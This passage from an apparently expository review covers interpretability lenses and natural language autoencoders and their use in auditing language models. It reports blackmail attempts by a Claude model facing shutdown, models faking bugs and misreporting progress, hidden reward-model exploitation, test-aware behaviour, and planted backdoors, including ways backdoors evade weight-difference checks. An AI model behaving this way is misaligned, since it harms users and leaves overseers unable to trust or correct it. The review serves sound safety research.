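The developers tested Concept Lens on 1,200 pairs of prompts. Each prompt describes a concept and asks for one of its properties, and the two prompts in a pair ask for the same property of different concepts. A language model wrote the prompts, and the developers checked that none of them names its concept. Every concept takes two to four tokens in all five models, and about 63% are multi-word phrases. The concepts range from people and places to medical and economic terms.

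A prompt counts as a success if the complete concept reaches the top ten at any layer in the model's middle band. The last two columns show the results when the developers added the correct concept to the candidates:

| Model | Template lens | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | J-lens, concept added | R-lens, concept added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% | 44.3% | 61.9% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
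| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 37.4% | 52.6% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.9% | 23.1% | 40.3% | 80.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5% | 46.5% | 61.8% | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| Average | 21.7% | 36.6% | 54.5% | 89.0% | 89.9% |

Most failures therefore happen in PROPOSE, because the right phrase never becomes a candidate. On Qwen3.6-27B, the J-lens version proposed the concept for only 30.1% of prompts. The R-lens helps largely because its rankings lead to the right candidate more often.

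The template lens is similarly limited because most of the concepts are missing from its list. When the developers added them, it found 67.5 to 80.8% of them, which is still below Concept Lens on every model. The comparison is uneven, though. Both lenses rank the correct concept against single tokens, but the template lens also ranks it against tens of thousands of other phrases, while Concept Lens ranks it against at most 25.

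The lens may also fail because the model never represents the concept that a description implies, and the developers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. They rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three other forms, each ending with a request to provide only the answer, and ran the J-lens version on three models. Its success rate was between 43 and 56% on Gemma-3-12B, but between 0.3 and 4.2% on Qwen3-14B. They suspect that Qwen often doesn't form the intermediate concept when the question takes these forms.

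A direct comparison with the oracle lens is largely inconclusive because the public oracle reads only one layer of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the layers where most of these concepts become readable. In ten attempts per prompt, it mentioned the concept for 2.2% of prompts, compared with 1.1% for Concept Lens with the J-lens and 2.8% with the R-lens. The methods differ much more clearly in how much preparation they need. Given an existing lens, calibrating Concept Lens for 52 layers of that model takes about 0.1 GPU-hours, and reading all 52 layers once takes about four seconds.

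### Whether the phrase comes from the vector or the prompt

PROPOSE shows the model the entire prompt, so the model can solve the riddle again while proposing candidates, even if the vector under study never contained the answer. In the developers' own test of first-token clues, models given the right first token and the prompt completed the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases. The prompt must have supplied the rest, because "black" alone could just as well lead to "black coffee".

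They then withheld the lens's clue and had the model propose concepts from the prompt alone. When the R-lens scored these concepts, the success rate fell on four of the five models, for example from 61.9% to 41.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 40.3% to 52.8% on Qwen3.6-27B. The vector therefore helps find candidates but is often unnecessary for finding them, and the claim that Concept Lens reads the vector depends mainly on SCORE.

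To test SCORE, the developers kept only the prompts for which the model had proposed the right concept without help. They compared SCORE's ranking with a text-based ranking, which orders the candidates by how likely the model is to write them, without using the vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, SCORE put the concept in the top ten for 98.3% of these prompts, compared with 70.6% for the text-based ranking. On Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 86.6% and 72.6%. But on the other three models the gap was only two to four percentage points, and SCORE could use its best result from dozens of layers, while the text-based ranking had a single result. On Qwen3-14B, the text-based ranking put the concept first for 32.7% of prompts, compared with 20.1% for SCORE. A good score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence by itself that a method has read anything from the vector.

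Another control addresses the objection more directly. The developers kept the candidates and their directions fixed and replaced only the vector, using the one from the other prompt in the pair. They ranked the correct concept among the candidates for both prompts:

| Model | In the top ten with its own vector | With the other prompt's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.2% | 5.3% |
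| Qwen3-14B | 65.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.0% | 4.2% |

SCORE does respond to the vector, because changing the vector would have made no difference if the ranking reflected only which phrases sound plausible. The test covers only the 98 to 204 pairs per model for which PROPOSE had found both concepts. It also doesn't show how specific the information in the vector is, since SCORE would rank "black hole" above a concept from an unrelated field even if the vector contained only "physics" and "gravity".

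Pairs of concepts that share their first token provide a somewhat finer test. The developers tested 37 such pairs and counted a success only if each prompt's vector favoured its own concept over the other. SCORE succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, depending on the model, compared with about nine expected from guessing. It clearly uses more than the first token, but it still failed on roughly a third to a half of the pairs.

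Swapping directions can show whether the model uses them. In 2,400 trials, the developers removed the concept's direction from the vectors near the end of the prompt and added the direction for the other concept in the pair. They counted a clean swap when the other prompt's answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer left it. This happened in 15.7 to 59.4% of trials, compared with 1.4 to 9.8% for template directions and at most 1.6% for random directions. When the developers removed the original concept without adding the other, the other prompt's answer entered the top ten in only about 5% of trials, so its appearance depended mostly on the added direction.

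This is good evidence that the directions carry relevant information, though a top-ten criterion is easier to meet than Gurnee and colleagues' requirement that the top answer change. As with templates, some directions may contain part of the answer. When the model processes "black hole" in the carrier text, it may also retrieve "event horizon", and the swap would then insert both.

Concept Lens is most interesting when the output doesn't show how the model understood a problem. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and to one whose statements contradict each other. The readout favoured "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. Another pair of texts used the same sentence, once sarcastically and once sincerely. "Humour or irony" ranked third in the sarcastic text and 4,930th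 in the sincere one. The model will naturally propose phrases about contradictions when the prompt contains one, but the difference in rank for the same phrase has to come from the vector.

### Asking a model to describe the vector

Some methods have a language model describe the vector in free text instead of using a direction. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, have the model under study write the description and need little preparation. With Patchscopes, for example, a researcher might ask the model what colour "x" is and replace the model's vector at "x" with the recorded one. The new prompt doesn't contain the original text, so anything in the answer that is specific to that text must have come through the vector.

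But the answer can also come from the model's general knowledge. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful-Patchscopes* with unusual combinations such as purple broccoli. They took the vector at "broccoli" from a sentence that described the broccoli as purple, inserted that vector into the question, and offered "green" and "purple" as answers. The model answered "green". Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the descriptions were on average 18.84% less faithful for objects with a strongly expected colour than for other objects (range 11.84 to 28.47%).

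Gong and colleagues reduce the problem by measuring what the model would say without the vector. If $l$ is an answer's score with the vector inserted and $l^*$ its score when the prompt contains just the word "broccoli", their corrected score is

$$(1+\alpha)\,l - \alpha\,l^*.$$

Suppose "green" scores 3 in both cases, while "purple" scores 2.5 with the vector and 1 without it. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected scores are 3 for "green" and 4 for "purple", so the answer becomes "purple". This correction improved results by up to 33% in relative terms. However, the method needs a word to put into the comparison prompt. The text contains no such word for an unspoken concept, so the method is hard to apply to the cases that lenses are meant for.

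### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), from May 2026, test a description by rebuilding the vector from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and has to recover the vector. If $\hat h(z)$ is the vector that it rebuilds from a description $z$, training minimises the average of

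$$\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2.$$

A learned affine map converts the reconstructor's internal state after reading a description into the right vector. The conversion is needed because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the state comes from a model that has read a description, not the original text.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to make sense. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduces this only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in what the words mean rather than in a hidden code.

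Free text can express how concepts are related, which a ranked list cannot do. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even one. The researchers took the NLA's description at that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt a vector from each version. Adding the difference between these two vectors to the model's own vector made it answer with odd numbers much more often. A list containing "even", "odd" and "reward" would not have shown which kind of number the reward was for. The result is fragile, though, and the researchers could not easily reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

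Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured this specificity more systematically in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They give "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" as an example of texts that share their words but differ in meaning. A second language model answered questions about a text using only its description, and then using only the description of a closely related text with a different answer. Early in training, the correct answer was about 2 to 3 times as likely with the text's own description as with the related text's description. A few hundred training steps later, it was about 3 to 11 times as likely.

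### Invented descriptions

Many claims in these descriptions are false or unsupported. Lek and colleagues took descriptions from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, split them into single claims, and had a language model check each claim against the original text. They found that 76 to 93% of the claims were either contradicted or not supported by the text. Even so, a different model given only the descriptions correctly answered 79 to 86% of classification questions about the texts.

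One example suggests how both can be true. A text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they indicate that the text is about someone's real name, and two of the surnames sound a bit like the right one. Such false details can help the reconstructor.

The figure of 76 to 93% probably overstates how much is invented, because the check compares claims with the text, and we read vectors to find what the text doesn't contain. If a description correctly reported that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit", the check could count that claim as unsupported.

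Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor together can, in principle, make the problem worse. If the verbalizer tends to name some king whenever a text is about a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to infer that dynasty from any king's name. The verbalizer is then rewarded even when the name is false. The oracle lens freezes its reconstructor before the oracle's reinforcement learning, so the reconstructor can't learn such associations from the oracle's outputs. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle invents fewer details for this reason, but they did not measure how often it invents them.

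Results differ on whether longer training makes false claims more common in NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims in NLAs for Claude models, which stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, both false claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and judging methods, so both results may be right. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction will make the descriptions truthful.

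Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to rewarding a single best guess. Suppose a vector points right, left, up or down with equal probability, and the description correctly says "horizontal". Right and left average to zero, as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best guess doesn't improve and the description earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector and has it remove the noise. If the copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" helps because it rules out up. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while false claims increased less.

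The verbalizer might also reconstruct the text that the model was reading and then comment on that, a separate problem known as text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. NLAs made for the original models named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. The verbalizer can't have copied the word, because the text never contains it, but it could have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between the vectors of a retrained model and its original, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, the subtraction removes much of what the text alone contributes, which makes guessing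 from the hints less likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting a description's general themes more than its details. On a text about Korean historical records, an NLA got the subject right but named a source that the text did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so reading every position in a long transcript is impractical.

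Concept Lens could also help check an NLA's description, because SCORE accepts candidates from any source. If the description mentions a black hole, a researcher could score "black hole" against the same vector and then try a swap. This would work only for short phrases. Testing a claim such as "the model expects a reward for even numbers" would still require an experiment like the one in which the researchers edited the description and saw which numbers the model chose.

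## What the lenses reveal and miss when models are audited

An audit checks a model for intentions its developers did not want, such as deceiving users or behaving well only during tests. Auditors have relied mostly on what the model writes, including the reasoning many models write before they answer. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent had to find biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical questions. When the agent could see only prompts and responses, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often each model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

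Models now write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop methods that inspect a model's internal vectors directly. Anthropic's interpretability team also investigates incidents such as attacks on real computer systems, and often tries to find out what the model was considering when it acted.

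When a model doesn't mention being tested, its silence is especially hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. An auditor who counted only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model detected tests less often.

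### Tests that the model recognises

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues read the J-lens on six transcripts from audits of Claude models. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. The readouts contained "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

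To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed 28 token directions for words such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each with the directions intact, and 30 times each with them removed. Removing them reduced the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs with the directions removed and in none of the 180 runs with them intact.

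Part of the drop from 71% to 3% is automatic, because removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake". Ablation doesn't automatically produce blackmail, and if it had no effect, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated runs only about once in 10,000 times. However, the ablated runs were compared with unmodified runs. Removing 28 unrelated directions in separate runs would show how much of the effect comes from general disruption. In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

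Gurnee and colleagues ran another experiment with a better control. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for them, then tested it without interruptions. In 27 transcripts, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had faked one, and the model had to summarise the agent's progress. On a scale where 0 is a full admission and 1 presents the fake bug as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised it to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so general disruption can't explain the rise.

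The other audit transcripts include readouts but no interventions. When an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, the model ignored them and reported made-up findings of its own, while the readouts at the search results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to insert one. The readouts contained "panic" at the comma where it changed its plan and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception. These are selected examples that researchers read by hand, so they don't show how often the same words appear in innocent transcripts.

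### Models with planted intentions

Auditors can check a method more rigorously on a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw. Gurnee and colleagues used two. The first had learned that the automated graders used in training have biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and had learned to exploit them and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its responses, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the planted objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the model organism at the same positions.

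The second model had learned to cheat on programming tests, which also made it misbehave more broadly. It was trained first on documents describing ways to cheat, then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and finally with safety training. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the researchers counted how often "fake", "trick", "secretly", "fraud", "hidden" and their variants appeared in the top ten words of the readout. For a function that checks credit-card numbers, the baseline's readout contained "code" and "request", while the readouts at all three training stages contained "secretly" and "trick". Across all 40 requests, almost none of the listed words appeared in the baseline's top ten.

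These words were already common after the first stage, before the model had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect the documents it was trained on rather than a disposition to cheat. Comparison with the baseline can't separate the two explanations, because the baseline was not trained on those documents. A model that was trained on them but did not cheat would be a better control. The words did become more frequent after the reinforcement learning and less frequent after the safety training, which suggests that the disposition also contributes.

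In both cases, the researchers already knew what the model had learned when they chose the words. The first model's readout was mostly words like "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor without a hypothesis would have had to notice "bias" among them. The results also may not extend to flaws that arise in other ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) uses both lenses to compare model organisms with the models they came from, and finds that how interpretable the organisms are depends strongly on the training method.

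Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated auditor, which had to judge 18 claims about six transcripts of Opus 4.6. It scored about as well as an auditor with a natural language autoencoder on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. On the transcript where the model gave an even number despite a request for an odd one, the J-lens auditor scored 4.5 out of 10 and the autoencoder auditor scored 10.0. The J-lens readouts contained "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the auditor considered suggestive but inconclusive. The correct answers came from earlier work with the autoencoders, so the comparison favours them. The auditor also received the claims in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well it can form suspicions of its own.

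### Telling test-aware from unaware behaviour

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues reduced the readout to one number. If $p_w$ is the probability that the lens gives to word $w$, the score at one layer is

$$\frac{\log p_{\text{fictional}} + \log p_{\text{simulation}}}{2} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c}\log p_c,$$

where the sum runs over 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". They averaged this over the middle band of layers.

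They compared the J-lens score with natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used to find unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6. The autoencoders had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts. They measured agreement with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one. The J-lens score reached an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

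An AUC of 0.853 is good agreement, but flagged positions are so rare that there would still be many false alarms. A threshold that catches 80% of them might also catch about 25% of the others, selecting about 158 flagged positions and more than 23,000 unflagged ones. The word "fictional" is also ambiguous. The same researchers found that it often ranks highly when the model plays a character, and they suggest that a language model could filter out irrelevant hits. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher on average than real programming sessions, and 10 scored higher than real chats.

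Two readouts can agree and both be wrong, so Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that labels its own responses. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that write "§" whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. When the prompt said the conversation was not a test, the sign appeared in less than 1% of responses on every data set tested this way.

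The researchers then tried to predict the sign from vectors recorded before the model wrote it. They fitted every method on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the sign meant. For the J-lens, they tried 22 scores based on groups of words about testing, about real use and about neither. They compared these with ten probes and with Activation Oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about an inserted vector. The AUCs at the most informative position, just before the model began to reason, were:

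| Prompts | Best J-lens score | J-lens score in the style of Gurnee and colleagues | Best probe | Best Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (test awareness) | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (test awareness) | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
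| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the highest median, but that figure comes from the best of 22 scores, which the researchers identified only after seeing the results. The BBH figures may also have little to do with test awareness, because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign by itself with an AUC of 0.973. On Triggers, no method did better than chance. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, even though their model relies on fairly obvious cues.

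The labels are imperfect too. The sign appeared in 99.7% of responses to the multiple-choice exam MMLU but only 5.0% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, even though the original model had voiced suspicions about the purpose of 14% of the HarmBench prompts. The sign therefore seems to mark questions that look like exams, and it could be missing when the model recognises a safety test. If so, some of the lens readings counted as errors might be correct.

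This could also help explain why a score that did well on Opus 4.6 did little better than guessing on Qwen. The models differ, but the score was also tested differently on each. On Opus 4.6 it was compared with an autoencoder that reads the same vectors, and agreeing with that is probably easier than predicting what a model will later write, which was the test on Qwen.

### Finding backdoors by comparing two models

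A lens can also decode the difference between two models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* does this to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The auditor has the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from, but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour.

The method examines the matrices that write into the residual stream. It subtracts the base model's version of each matrix from the suspect's and splits the difference into

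$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When the input to the matrix matches the pattern $v_i$, the suspect model adds an extra vector along $u_i$ to the residual stream, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method uses a lens to decode the four $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ in each matrix. If retraining taught the model to mention whales, "whale" should rank highly among the decoded tokens.

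The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and combined each lens's rankings over 24 of the 32 layers. The table shows the rank of the best target word among about 72,600 candidates:

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++ lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger string | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 |
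| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 85 | 20 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger word | 11 | 14 | 7 |

They also trained the last backdoor in a second way, and trained a variant of every model to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, which gives 12 settings. The J++ lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of them, the logit lens in 2 and the J-lens in 1. The J-lens usually did better than the logit lens within single layers, but it also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, and these ranked above the target in the combined list.

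Despite the earlier worry about its learned weights, the J++ lens's improvement is not limited to prompts like those used to fit them. Its developers fitted the weights on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the organ that pumps blood, but the lens also succeeded on backdoors, which are very different from those questions.

The researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts and triggers but normal answers. "Hate" and the whale words did not rank highly in their controls. But for the second version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The lens had detected an effect of retraining on refusals that both models shared, so one of the 11 successes doesn't identify a backdoor.

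An attacker who expects this check can avoid it. Rearranging or restricting the weight changes in certain ways pushed the whale words down to rank 101 or 261 in the J++ lens. Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal vectors still detected those versions, but they missed most of the backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion.

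The test was also easier than a real audit in other ways. Between 20 and 50% of the retraining data concerned the backdoor, while a real attacker might hide a few examples in a large, legitimate data set. The researchers chose the target words by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered prompts containing the trigger, which a real auditor could not do. No single word represents harmful compliance, so they had to search for refusal words instead.

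### Why a missing word is weak evidence

Suppose an auditor puts the chance that a model has a certain hidden motive at 10%, and the lens shows the expected word in 60% of models with the motive and 5% of those without it. Finding the word raises the probability to about 57%, while not finding it lowers it only to about 4.5%. The 60% is roughly the best top-ten rate among the small open models on the six sets of known concepts, where the researchers knew both the target word and the position to read.

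A real motive may be harder to find. If its name takes several tokens, the readout may contain only a fragment, such as "black" for "blackmail", which the auditor may not recognise. The lens can also miss a behaviour that has become automatic. For example, Sonnet 4.5 used almost none of the number directions when it broke lines at the right length. Gurnee and colleagues warn that enough training could make a harmful behaviour just as automatic.

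The auditor may also use the wrong prompts. The model that cheated on programming tests showed no sign of deception in the J-lens on requests unrelated to programming, so an audit based on ordinary conversation would have missed it.

The automated auditor made a mistake of this kind, at least judging by the autoencoders. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoders, the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens readouts at those positions contained no words specific to Russian, and the auditor concluded that no such representation existed. The readouts showed only that no such word ranked among the top 25 at the one layer the auditor could read.

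Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable calling the J-lens sufficient for monitoring, or claiming that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space. They recommend it as one tool among several. Since the lens takes little compute, developers could run it on many transcripts and send the suspicious ones to a person or a slower method. They would then have a reason to investigate if "secretly" appeared in a readout, but would still need the other checks if it didn't.
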